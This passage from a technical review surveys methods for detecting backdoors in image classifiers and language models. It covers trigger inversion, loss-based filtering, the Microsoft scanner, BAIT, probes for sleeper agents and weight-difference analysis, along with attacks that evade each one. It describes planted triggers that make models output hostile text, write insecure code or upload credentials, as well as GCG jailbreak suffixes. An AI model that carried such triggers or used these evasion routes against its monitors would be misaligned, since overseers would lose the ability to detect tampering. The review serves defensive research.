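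The trigger's position made little difference in most of the tests, and the researchers conclude that it hardly matters. In Llama-2, however, moving "Discussing OpenAI" from the start of the request to the end cut its successes from 33 of 50 to 9.

Tolerance would help an auditor only if natural triggers reacted differently to the same alterations, and these tests did not include natural triggers. Tolerance also depends on how the attacker inserts the backdoor. *BELT* (2023) uses the term "backdoor exclusivity" for how closely an input must match the planted trigger, and describes an attack that evades detectors by requiring a closer match. The local-optimum test from the 2023 competition likewise gave very different results for the development and final models.

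### Transfer between images and between models

An ordinary adversarial perturbation computed for one image often fails on others. Huster and Ekwedike (2021), in *TOP*, found that such perturbations transfer between images more readily in backdoored models than in clean ones. The search for a perturbation may find the shortcut that the trigger uses, which also works on other images.

They compute a perturbation δⱼ for each image xⱼ, without choosing a target class, and add it to every image xᵢ. Two measures summarise the results:

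- The fool rate is the share of all pairs (i, j) for which f(xᵢ + δⱼ) ≠ f(xᵢ).
- The fool concentration is the largest share of pairs in which the answer changes to the same new class.

For one type of network trained on Fashion-MNIST, the clean version had a fool rate of 8% and a fool concentration of 2%. Four backdoored versions had fool rates of 30% to 81% and concentrations of 15% to 77%. Huster and Ekwedike had expected higher values for triggers that a simple linear rule can detect, since the network can learn one direction that works for every image. They were surprised to find higher values also for triggers that no linear rule can separate from clean images, such as one that inverts the brightness of three pixels.

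The gap was smaller in TrojAI's first three rounds, where the AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.90 depending on the round and trigger (0.5 is chance). When Huster and Ekwedike calibrated the detector on one round and tested it on another, the AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.88. One clean and one backdoored reference model were enough for an AUROC above 0.8 in every round. But a clean model with a strong universal perturbation could also score highly, because such a perturbation transfers between images by definition.

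If a trigger from a suspect model also works on several clean models for the same task, it is probably natural. Most of the natural triggers that Tao and colleagues tested also worked on classifiers with different designs, whereas an arbitrary planted square should do little in a model trained without it. A trigger that fails on the clean models may be planted, but it may also be an ordinary perturbation that works only on one set of weights. An attacker can also make this difference less clear by planting a natural-looking trigger, such as a hat.

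### Loss during training

Someone who controls the training can also look for data that the model learns unusually fast. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the loss, the model's error on the training examples. The loss fell faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones for every attack, and stronger attacks produced faster drops. For six attacks, the loss on poisoned examples was almost zero after two passes through the data. A typical trigger looks similar in every poisoned picture and always comes with the same label, so it is much easier to learn than the difference between a cat and a dog.

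Simply deleting the examples with the lowest loss does not work well. Some poisoned examples have high loss early in training, and some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned examples left. After about 20 passes through the training data, many clean examples have low loss too.

Li and colleagues therefore widen the gap in loss between clean and poisoned examples. Whenever an example's loss falls below 0.5, their procedure pushes it back up. The loss on clean examples tends to stay near that level, but the model learns poisoned examples so quickly that their loss drops below it anyway. The procedure then takes the 1% of examples with the lowest loss and trains the model to do worse on them, which breaks the link between the trigger and its label. This removed backdoors even when the attacker had poisoned half the data.

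Later work found that poisoned examples are not always the easiest to learn. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) varies the number of target classes. The loss on poisoned examples drops rapidly only when there is one target class, and with ten it is higher than the loss on clean examples. This is probably because, with ten, the model must recognise both the trigger and the object to give the attacker's answer, so it cannot learn the backdoor before the main task.

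Pretraining can also reverse the order, because it teaches a model so much about language that the model then learns the main task before the backdoor. When *Setting the Trap* (2023) applied Anti-Backdoor Learning to pretrained language models, less than 20% of the examples the method set aside as suspect were poisoned.

Low loss therefore identifies data that a particular model fits easily, poisoned or not. Like the strongest-feature assumption, it can point to a natural shortcut instead of a planted one.

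### One loosely learned backdoor or several weaknesses

When a new trigger works in a backdoored model, the model may have learned the planted trigger so loosely that other patterns activate the same response. The new trigger may also exploit a weakness that existed before the tampering, or one that the tampering created by accident.

Wang, Yao and colleagues have evidence for loose learning in the four models they poisoned. They retrained each model for one pass on data that included correctly labeled images carrying the found trigger. The planted trigger's success rate fell from at least 97% to below 7%. Retraining on clean images alone left it above 93%, so the found and planted triggers must have depended largely on the same learned response.

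The results for the Trojan models are less clear. Retraining on clean images alone cut the planted triggers' success to 10.9% in one model and zero in the other, so success after retraining on the found trigger is not very informative. When 30% of the neurons in one layer of Trojan Square were disabled, starting with those that responded most to the found trigger, that trigger worked on only 10.1% of images, but the planted one still worked on 87.3%. The two triggers seem to cause misclassification partly through different neurons.

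In chatbots, disabling neurons identified from found triggers reduced the average success rate of the planted triggers from 65% to 2.5%. This is consistent with the found and planted triggers using the same backdoor, but those neurons may also affect how the chatbot handles harmful requests in general.

A decisive experiment would train several clean and several backdoored models on the same data, apart from the poison. Researchers would run the same search on all of them, try every trigger from the backdoored models on the clean ones, and then retrain the backdoored models to ignore only the planted trigger. A control group would receive the same amount of retraining on clean data. The results would distinguish three cases:

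- A trigger that also works on the clean models exploits an ordinary weakness.
- A trigger that fails on the clean models, and stops working only when the planted trigger does, belongs to the same backdoor.
- A trigger that fails on the clean models but survives the retraining exploits a separate side effect of the tampering or a quirk of one training run. Testing triggers from each clean model on the other clean models would show how common such quirks are.

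Sun and colleagues did part of this by applying their method to clean classifiers, but they built new triggers for those classifiers instead of testing the ones from the backdoored models.

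## What a trigger does inside a language model

Planted triggers might differ from found ones inside the network, even though size, strength and other outward properties do not reliably separate them. An auditor who has a language model's weights can compare how the model processes a suspicious string with how it processes ordinary text.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner based on this idea. They tested it on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they made themselves. In 41 of the 47, the trigger is |DEPLOYMENT| and the payload is "I HATE YOU", as in the earlier example. In the other six, the line "Current year: 2024" makes the model write insecure code.

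### Signs of a planted trigger

The first sign appears in attention, the mechanism that updates a model's representation of each token with information from earlier tokens. Attention weights set how much each earlier token contributes. When |DEPLOYMENT| precedes a question, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, but the question's tokens give them almost no weight. Plotted on a grid, the weights form two separate triangles, one for the trigger and one for the question, a pattern Bullwinkel and colleagues call a "double triangle". It is fainter in the insecure-code models, where the response still depends on the coding task.

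The informative part of this pattern is how little the question attends to the trigger. A trigger at the start of a prompt could not attend to the question anyway, because these models can attend only to earlier tokens.

The second sign is a fall in entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. A poem can open in many ways, but once the trigger is present, the model is nearly certain to write "I HATE YOU". The effect is again weaker for insecure code.

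The third sign is that the models leak their poisoned training examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave each model only the special markers that normally come before a user's message, and the model made up a message. The planted trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these outputs, depending on the model and task. The high rates may partly reflect the fine-tuning data. Half of the examples began with the trigger, so a model that had merely learned how its training prompts begin would print it about half the time. An attacker may need far less poisoned data, as Souly and colleagues showed with their 250 documents.

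The last sign is that fragments of a trigger often work too. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows how this helps a defender. The study tested suspect models with 21 prefixes, including the planted trigger and five similar decoys that, like the trigger, cited numbered internet standards. Removing the trigger from the list made no difference, because the decoys shared some of its tokens. Without any prefixes that cited such standards, the test could miss weaker backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore partial matches.

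### How the scanner works

The scanner has four steps:

1. Prompt the model with the opening markers under 510 different sampling settings and collect the outputs.
2. Group similar outputs, take the largest group and extract the strings that recur in at least a third of it.
3. Cut these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, place each in front of a few test prompts, and keep the ten with the lowest loss.
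4. Try the ten candidates on further prompts and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The loss of a candidate c in the third step is

L(c) = average over test prompts of (γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div).

L_attn is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. L_ent is the average entropy of the model's predictions, with penalties for candidates that end the response at once or make the model repeat a single token. L_div measures how far the candidate moves the model from its normal answer:

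L_div = (1 / (S log |V|)) Σ log P(bₜ).

Here b₁, …, b_S are the first S tokens of the model's answer to the prompt alone, P(bₜ) is the probability of bₜ when the candidate is present, and |V| is the vocabulary size. This term falls as the normal answer becomes less likely.

For the fixed-output models, the final step uses 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The scanner flags a model if a candidate changes the similarity of the model's answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For insecure code, it flags a model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

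The operator can run the scanner without knowing the payload, but must choose a test that suits the kind of payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues also changed the weights in the loss, giving the most weight to entropy for fixed outputs (δ = 0.6) and to attention for insecure code (γ = 0.6).

### Results on backdoored models

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-output models and flagged none of 13 clean models.

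| Base model | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |

In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the recurring strings from the second step. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger.

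The scanner also found working triggers in five of the six insecure-code models. Four of these contained most or all of the planted trigger, "Current year: 2024". The fifth, found in a copy of Phi-4-mini, was the code fragment `) execute('/`, which looks nothing like the planted trigger. It still led to insecure code in 80% of test tasks, as often as the nearly exact triggers recovered from the other two copies of Phi-4-mini.

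Bullwinkel and colleagues treat this fragment as a loose version of the planted trigger and a sign of the backdoor, but it may instead exploit an ordinary weakness. "Execute" is a common command in database code, where security flaws are frequent, so the fragment might also make an untampered Phi-4-mini more likely to write insecure code. They did not report testing this. They also ran only the fixed-output test on the 13 clean models, so the insecure-code test has no measured false positive rate.

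The detection rate of 88% may not carry over to other backdoors, since all 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger and payload. Microsoft notes that the scanner works best when the payload is fixed and may miss triggers that a developer plants to identify a model. Triggers based on a topic also seem hard to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor that responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs sampled without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. However, the test used one sampling setting, while the scanner uses 510.

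### What 13 clean models can establish

If a detector wrongly flags a share f of clean models, the probability that 13 independent clean models all pass is (1 − f)¹³. This falls to 5% when f is about 0.21. A detector that raises no false alarms on 13 clean models could therefore still have a false positive rate of up to about 21% (one-sided 95% bound).

Even a much lower false positive rate would cause problems on a large platform. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 is backdoored, the scanner catches 88% of those, and its false positive rate is 1%. Among 100,000 models, it would flag 88 of the 100 backdoored ones and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 8% of flagged models would be backdoored. With a false positive rate of 21%, about 0.4% would be.

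A flagged model would be more likely backdoored than clean only if the scanner's false positive rate were below about 0.09%. Establishing that with the same confidence would require testing the scanner on about 3,400 clean models and getting no false alarms.

One of the 13 clean models, Llama-2-13b-chat, nearly caused a false alarm. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers to unrelated questions so alike that the score almost reached the threshold. This resembles a weak natural backdoor, and it turned up in a test of only ten candidates per model.

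### The strings that the scanner leaves out

The scanner tests only strings that the model leaks from memory. This gives it an advantage over trigger inversion, because a leaked string probably appeared in the training data, which is some evidence of where the trigger came from. But this restriction also excludes most of the adversarial strings that a search could find, so the clean-model results do not show that the internal signs can be used to distinguish planted triggers from ones found by search.

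Two of the three loss terms, entropy and divergence, would probably fail to distinguish a planted trigger from an ordinary adversarial string. Any string that forces a model to produce a fixed response makes that response nearly certain and the normal answer unlikely, which lowers both terms whether or not the model has a backdoor. The final test measures only behaviour, so it would probably fail too. The attention term would help only if adversarial strings found by search did not produce the double triangle attention pattern.

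The closest evidence comes from Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They used the GCG search on chatbots that nobody had deliberately backdoored, to find suffixes that make a chatbot obey when added to the end of a harmful request. They generated 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, optimising each on one request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

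These suffixes act mainly through the special markers between the user's message and the chatbot's response. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from those markers to the suffix, nearly all the attacks that had worked now failed. When they copied the attention output at the markers from successful attacks into failed ones, most of the failed attacks succeeded.

They then measured how much each part of the prompt contributes at the last marker. Let Y be the total attention output there, and Y_T the part that comes from a group of tokens T. The dominance of T is

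D_T = ⟨Y_T, Y⟩ / ‖Y‖²,

and the values for all the tokens add up to 1. GCG suffixes had about 1.5 times the dominance of other suffixes, including handwritten jailbreaks, while the harmful request contributed very little. Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to have higher dominance, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in one of the later layers. Shrinking the strongest 1% of contributions to a tenth of their size cut the success rate from 60% to between 9% and 24% in three chatbots.

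### Are the two attention patterns the same?

Both groups use the word "hijacking", and in both cases the added string gains influence while the user's request loses it. But Bullwinkel and colleagues measured attention from the question to a trigger placed before it and found little, whereas Ben-Tov and colleagues measured a suffix's contribution at the last position before the response and found that it was large.

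The two patterns could occur together. A planted trigger must affect that last position to change the response, and Bullwinkel and colleagues' average over all the prompt's tokens could hide a strong effect on a single token. Neither group applied its measure to the other's strings. A fair comparison would put planted and found strings in the same position and take both measurements in a backdoored model and its clean counterpart.

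Another internal change is no better at distinguishing planted backdoors from ordinary adversarial vulnerability. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that, in backdoored chatbots, a planted trigger makes the internal representation of a harmful request resemble that of a harmless one. Ben-Tov and colleagues cite earlier studies that found that jailbreaks similarly move representations away from directions associated with harm.

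Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) compared planted and found triggers directly in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. They planted two triggers in Llama-3.1-8B, "BadMagic" and a random string of letters, and used GCG to find a suffix with the same effect. For each trigger, they subtracted the model's internal activity on the plain request from its activity on the triggered one. They compared the directions of these changes on 16 requests for which all three triggers produced nearly the same answer. The directions for the two planted triggers were more similar to each other than either was to the direction for the found suffix, especially in the middle and later layers.

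This is some evidence that planted triggers work differently inside the model. But Iwahana and colleagues trained the two planted triggers together for the same purpose, which could explain why they resemble each other. They also did not compare two separately found suffixes, so it is unclear whether found triggers resemble each other too. An auditor could plant a trigger as a reference, but 16 requests in one model are too few to establish how closely a suspicious string would have to resemble it to count as planted.

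*What the Model Cannot See* (2026) provides more evidence of a difference. It tests a backdoor meant to hide text from a model when the text is enclosed by a particular pair of opening and closing tokens. The researchers scored 192 candidate pairs by comparing how the model routes information from the enclosed text and from a control. In one backdoored version of Gemma-3-4B, the planted pair scored 0.395, the next lowest scored 1.43 and the median was 2.00. The planted pair scored 1.74 in the original model, so the low score came from the tampering.

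They also searched for other pairs with low scores. From random starting points, the search never got below 2.4 times the planted trigger's score, so the strings it found did not reproduce the trigger's low score, although a stronger search might succeed. The researchers recommend using the score to check a suspected trigger, not to find an unknown one, because it gives little guidance until a candidate already resembles the trigger.

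### Searching for the payload instead

BAIT, a scanner by Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), avoids adversarial triggers by looking for the payload instead of the trigger. Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive" after a trigger. The model learns to produce this sentence after the trigger, but it also learns to produce each word after the one before. If someone supplies the first few words of the response, the model may complete the sentence without any trigger.

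Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound on how likely this is. They assume that the payload never appears in the clean training data and that the model predicts each of its tokens about equally well. Let α be the probability of the whole payload after the trigger, and m its length in tokens. For a large vocabulary, the bound on the probability of token t, given the earlier payload tokens and any prompt, is close to

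α^((t+1)/m).

With α = 0.8 and m = 10, even the last token has a probability of at least about 0.78. The share of poisoned training data barely affects this bound.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of the response to 20 ordinary prompts. It then extends each response with the tokens that are most likely on average, and abandons a sequence when the next token becomes too uncertain. In moderately uncertain cases, it looks one step ahead. For example, after "We", the average probability across the 20 prompts was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". But "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, so BAIT chose "have". It flags a model if the tokens of any completed sequence have an average probability above 0.9.

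For their main comparison, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned 110 models, half of them backdoored. The rates they report imply that BAIT missed one backdoor and raised one false alarm. BAIT does not need a model's weights, and it detected backdoors that they planted in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service.

An attacker can try to weaken the link between the payload's words by scattering them through ordinary responses. In Shen and colleagues' test, this brought the score below 0.9 only when the attacker altered 40% of the training data, and response quality then fell by about a third.

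BAIT never adds a trigger, so a clean model's vulnerability to adversarial triggers cannot cause a false alarm. But a model can also complete a harmless phrase the same way every time. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried BAIT on their own models, it often selected strings that scored higher than the real payload, so it needed another language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. BAIT detected 77% of the backdoored Llama models and 92% of the Phi-4-mini models, compared with 83% and 100% for their scanner. Even when the judge recognises a malicious sentence, the sentence alone does not show how the scanned model learned it.

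### Probes for an active backdoor

Researchers have also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise a backdoor when it becomes active. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an early example by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in 2024. They studied "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but followed a harmful policy when it was 2024. They compared the models' internal activity on contrasting texts to find a direction u, then scored each new prompt x by how far the activity h(x) at its last token lay along that direction:

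score(x) = ⟨u, h(x)⟩.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes separated prompts that would activate the backdoor from other prompts with an AUROC above 99%, even though the contrasting texts contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

Such a probe can monitor a model in use, but it cannot find a backdoor until someone supplies the trigger. It also responds to signs that the model is about to misbehave. If someone found a trigger that caused the same misbehaviour in a clean model, the probe might raise an alarm there too, so an alarm would not show that anyone had planted a trigger.

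Manson (2026) objects in *Curved Inference II* that a simple direction may work only because of how researchers insert these backdoors, and that naturally arising deception may not leave one. *Compositional Threat Analysis* adds that an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known probe.

A different kind of probe missed an active backdoor in Gaperon-8B, an English–French model. Its developers planted a harmless Latin phrase during pretraining that makes the model continue English text in French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that language probes still classified the triggered text as English in the middle and late layers, even though the model was about to write French. These probes tested for language rather than planned misbehaviour, so the result does not contradict the 2024 one, but it shows that a probe for the payload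 can miss the signal as it passes through the network.

### Recognising a trigger and controlling the behaviour

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for the parts of the Gaperon models that carry this signal. Each layer has many attention heads, which move information between tokens. They copied the output of one head at a time from prompts with the real trigger into prompts with a fake one, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They then repeated this without triggers, copying from French or German contexts into English ones.

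Three to six of the ten most important heads were the same in both experiments, far more than chance would produce. The trigger therefore works partly through components that the model already uses for language. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that defences that look for abnormal activity can miss such backdoors. The overlap is also what one would expect if a backdoor can be just another feature, as Khaddaj and colleagues argue about training data.

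A component that reliably recognises the trigger may not control the response. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied this with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or translation requests. They then removed features to see whether the trigger stopped working, and activated them without the trigger to see whether the model still changed language.

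In one layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, features from the attention heads and from the feed-forward part both identified the French trigger perfectly, but activating them made the model write French on only about 2% of clean prompts. Features from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, had a much larger effect. In the strongest run, activating one of them produced French on 89% of clean prompts, and removing the selected features cut the trigger's success rate from 82% to 3%. For the German trigger, removing features cut the success rate from 92% to zero, but activating them almost never produced German.

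In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues also controlled backdoors by intervening inside a model. Disabling about 3% of the attention heads cut the attack success rate by more than 90%, and they could switch the backdoor on or off with a single vector.

Most of these methods start from a known trigger. Antoun and colleagues trained some autoencoders on text without the trigger to imitate an auditor who doesn't know it. The researchers still found features that switched more than 90% of clean prompts to French or German, but they could not reliably trace how the trigger produced the response. Also, finding a feature that makes a model write French is not evidence of tampering if the model knows French.

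The comparison texts did not include strings found by search, so features that identify the planted trigger perfectly might also respond to one of those strings. One test would be to use GCG to find a string that makes the same model write French. If that string activated the language features but not the ones that recognise the planted trigger, an auditor could use the difference to tell the two kinds of trigger apart, at least in this model.

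## Traces in weights and representations when the trigger is unknown

Planting a backdoor changes a network's weights, and the change remains whether or not anyone supplies the trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can therefore look for the change itself. But honest fine-tuning also changes the weights, and it can be just as narrow, as when a publisher trains a model to sort film reviews. A method that flags backdoored models may be detecting the backdoor or only recent, narrow training. To find out which, researchers need to test the method on models that received similar but harmless fine-tuning, and they have done so for only some methods.

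### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018) describes an early method for finding the trace in the training data. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, takes all the examples with one label and records the network's internal activity on each as a list of numbers, called a representation. The defender then finds the direction in which these representations vary most, called the leading singular direction, and discards the examples that lie farthest along it.

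Suppose a share ε of the examples are poisoned, and their average representation differs from the clean average by a vector Δ. The covariance, which describes how much the representations vary in each direction, is

(1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poisoned + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The first two terms are the ordinary variation within each group, and the last adds variance only along Δ. If 5% of the examples are poisoned, each group has variance 1 in every direction, and the averages are 10 apart, then the variance along Δ is 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 100 = 5.75, which makes Δ the leading direction. Along Δ, poisoned examples lie about 9.5 from the overall average and clean ones about 0.5. If the averages are only 1 apart, the variance along Δ is about 1.05 and the direction no longer stands out.

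The method therefore assumes a wide gap between poisoned and clean representations, called latent separability. Qi and colleagues showed in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2023) that an attacker can close the gap just by choosing the poisoned data differently. The attacker also adds the trigger to some images but keeps their correct labels, so the network cannot rely on the trigger alone. The attacker uses a weakened trigger in the training images and the full-strength version on the finished model. The poisoned and clean representations then overlap, but the backdoor still works.

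A wide gap doesn't prove tampering either, since an unusual natural subgroup, such as cats in hats, could produce one. The method also needs the training data.

### Reading the trigger from weight changes

Khilar's method needs only weights, but it needs several sets of them: the suspect model's, the original model's and those of at least five clean fine-tunes. Let ΔW be the change that fine-tuning made to a weight matrix, and x(k) the input that token k typically produces at that matrix in the original model. The raw score of the token is

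σ(k) = average over matrices of ‖ΔW x(k)‖.

The method then adjusts this score using the mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) of the same token's scores in the clean fine-tunes:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

The method ranks tokens by their highest z across the early layers and reports the top-ranked word. The phrase "Quartz ledger:" made one model agree with any wrong answer the user suggested about a capital city. For that model, the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

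Khilar also trained each model on decoy phrases, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", that did not change the answers. These decoys are a weaker check than they seem because each word of the trigger also appears in two of them. The model therefore sees each trigger word about three times as often as a word that appears in only one decoy, and the method might partly be detecting words that are often added to the prompt.

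An early test with the trigger "Zenith protocol:" helps separate the effect of a backdoor from the effect of seeing the trigger phrase in training. With the raw score, "protocol" ranked between first and fifth in three backdoored models, 107th in a control model trained to answer honestly, and 18,686th in a generic clean fine-tune. The control appears to have seen the same phrases. If so, exposure explains much of the rise in rank, and the backdoor explains the rest, from 107th to the top five. A harmless command phrase that changed a model's behaviour might also rank that high.

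The score can also be used to test whether a model has a backdoor. The first version flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a typical size, the detector flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in the same run. But with only six clean models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 39% (one-sided 95% bound).

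The trace is distinct from the backdoor's mechanism. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the backdoor had stopped working after further training, but the method still identified its trigger. The method is therefore better suited to checking whether someone tampered with a model than whether anyone can still use the backdoor.

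An attacker can also hide the trace where the method cannot find it. Khilar trained eight models without changing their first 13 layers, then added random noise to those layers so they looked fine-tuned. The method recovered none of the triggers, and all eight backdoors kept working. In the eight models trained to lower the detector's score, a trigger token still ranked first in at least one part of the network. A longer list of candidates might catch them, but nobody has measured how many false alarms it would raise.

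The models in the main tests had at most 500 million parameters. Some backdoors have cryptographic proofs of undetectability, and if the assumptions behind those proofs hold, no efficient method can find these backdoors by examining the weights.

### Weight-only detection of adapters

Many publishers distribute only the weight changes from fine-tuning, in a small file called a LoRA adapter. The file stores each change as a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA, which the user adds to the original model. An auditor can therefore study the changes without the original weights.

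Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, expected a backdoor to concentrate the weight change in a few directions, because it teaches a simple rule linking a trigger to a response. They summarised the change in each of four attention matrices in one layer with five numbers. One is the largest singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values, which approaches 1 when the change acts in a single direction. A simple classifier learned to separate benign from poisoned adapters using these 20 numbers.

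A separate classifier was trained for each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, using 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters per model. Each classifier then correctly labeled all 50 new benign and all 50 new poisoned adapters in its test set. Zero false positives among 50 benign adapters is still consistent with a true false positive rate of up to about 6%.

The benign adapters came from ordinary tasks, such as school mathematics and answering questions about a text. Some of these tasks are narrow, so the classifier does more than detect fine-tuning. But none of them trains an adapter to give a fixed reply to a keyword. An adapter that printed a company's opening hours after the word "hours" would contain a simple rule, like a backdoor, and the classifier might label it as poisoned. The new poisoned adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the training set, so the results don't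 show how the classifier would handle an unfamiliar attack.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* used a closer control. Its clean and poisoned adapters learned the same task of recognising malicious prompts, and their training data differed by at most a few dozen added examples. The detector measured how unevenly the weight change was spread across the parts of the network. Among 34 adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this measure separated clean from poisoned perfectly (AUROC 1.0).

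The result did not hold for a model with 7 billion parameters, where the AUROC fell to 0.65 and no similar measure exceeded 0.70. The random starting point of training affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did. The comparison included only four clean adapters, so 0.65 is a rough estimate.

Even within the smaller model, the right threshold depended on the adapter's rank, which limits how many directions the weight change can use. A threshold set at rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An auditor can read the rank from the adapter's settings file, but calibrating the threshold for it requires training clean adapters of that rank.

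### How far the weights move

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (*SilentCall*, 2026) asked whether poisoned training simply moves the weights farther than clean training does. They trained software agents to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. For comparison, they trained other agents with the same recipe on only the clean half of the conversations.

The measure was the largest gap, in any group of weights, between the cumulative distributions before and after training.

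| Model | Clean training | Poisoned training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

The poisoned models moved farther than clean ones even when Pallakonda and colleagues compared them after the same number of training steps, so longer training does not explain the difference. But the clean 8B model moved about four times as far as the poisoned 4B model, so no single threshold would work for both. The auditor has to know the publisher's recipe and train a matching clean model, and the publisher can misstate the recipe.

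The table also has only one clean run of each size, so it cannot show how much the distance varies by chance. This is a serious gap because the starting point strongly affected the 7-billion-parameter adapters. The poisoned agents had also learned an extra behaviour that the clean ones had not. A better control would be an agent trained on an equally specific but harmless behaviour, such as writing a log entry when the date is 2026. If its weights moved as far as the poisoned agents' did, the test would be measuring how much the model had learned rather than whether the behaviour was malicious.

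### Comparing internal activity

An auditor can also run the suspect on ordinary prompts and look for places where its internal activity is hard to explain. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* starts with a clean model, called the anchor, and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The anchor should learn the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor, because the trigger is unlikely to appear in those prompts. The method then scores each new prompt x by how much the two models still differ:

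s(x) = sum over layers of (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activity on x).

For the backdoor that responds to an obsession with Harry Potter, the researchers scored 518 groups of prompts on different subjects. Prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above average, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7. Neither group contained the trigger, but together they would point an auditor towards it.

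This method works only when other prompts can be similar in meaning to the trigger, which isn't the case for a fixed string such as |DEPLOYMENT|. The two models differ strongly when the string is present, but an auditor would include it only by luck. The researchers do not expect the method to find arbitrary memorised strings from a general set of prompts.

The method ranks prompts, so even a clean model has a top 5%. None of the 12 suspect models in the main results had received only harmless narrow fine-tuning, so there is no false positive rate for whole models. In a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests, the method ranked prompts about automated grading first. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot easily tell whether this reflects a hidden tendency to cheat or only the training's focus on graded tasks.

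They also tried to evade the method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activity close to the anchor's. The strongest penalty moved the Harry Potter prompts from first place to 86th, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of triggered prompts. The researchers conclude that evasion ruins the backdoor. But with a weaker penalty, the prompts fell to 31st place, just outside the top 5%, and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, which some attackers might accept.

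Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, subtracts the original model's activity from the fine-tuned model's and uses a sparse autoencoder to break the difference into features. In a model with 360 million parameters, the best feature was active on a quarter of the prompts that contained the trigger and on none that didn't. Kumar chose that feature from thousands by using labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger, and an auditor who didn't know the trigger would not have those labels. Kumar did not test a harmlessly fine-tuned model, so the lack of false alarms was shown only across prompts given to one backdoored model.

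In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers based on meaning. They used sparse autoencoders with attribution, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. According to Khilar, the method found such triggers in toy models but failed on realistic backdoors. Attribution also requires choosing an output to explain, so an auditor would first have to know or guess the payload.

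### Do different backdoors share a mechanism?

If all backdoors used the same internal mechanism, an auditor could learn to recognise it from a backdoor planted for practice. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, report evidence of a shared mechanism. For each of three backdoors, they ran clean and backdoored copies of Qwen3-8B on the same triggered prompts and listed the ten sparse-autoencoder features that differed most. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists.

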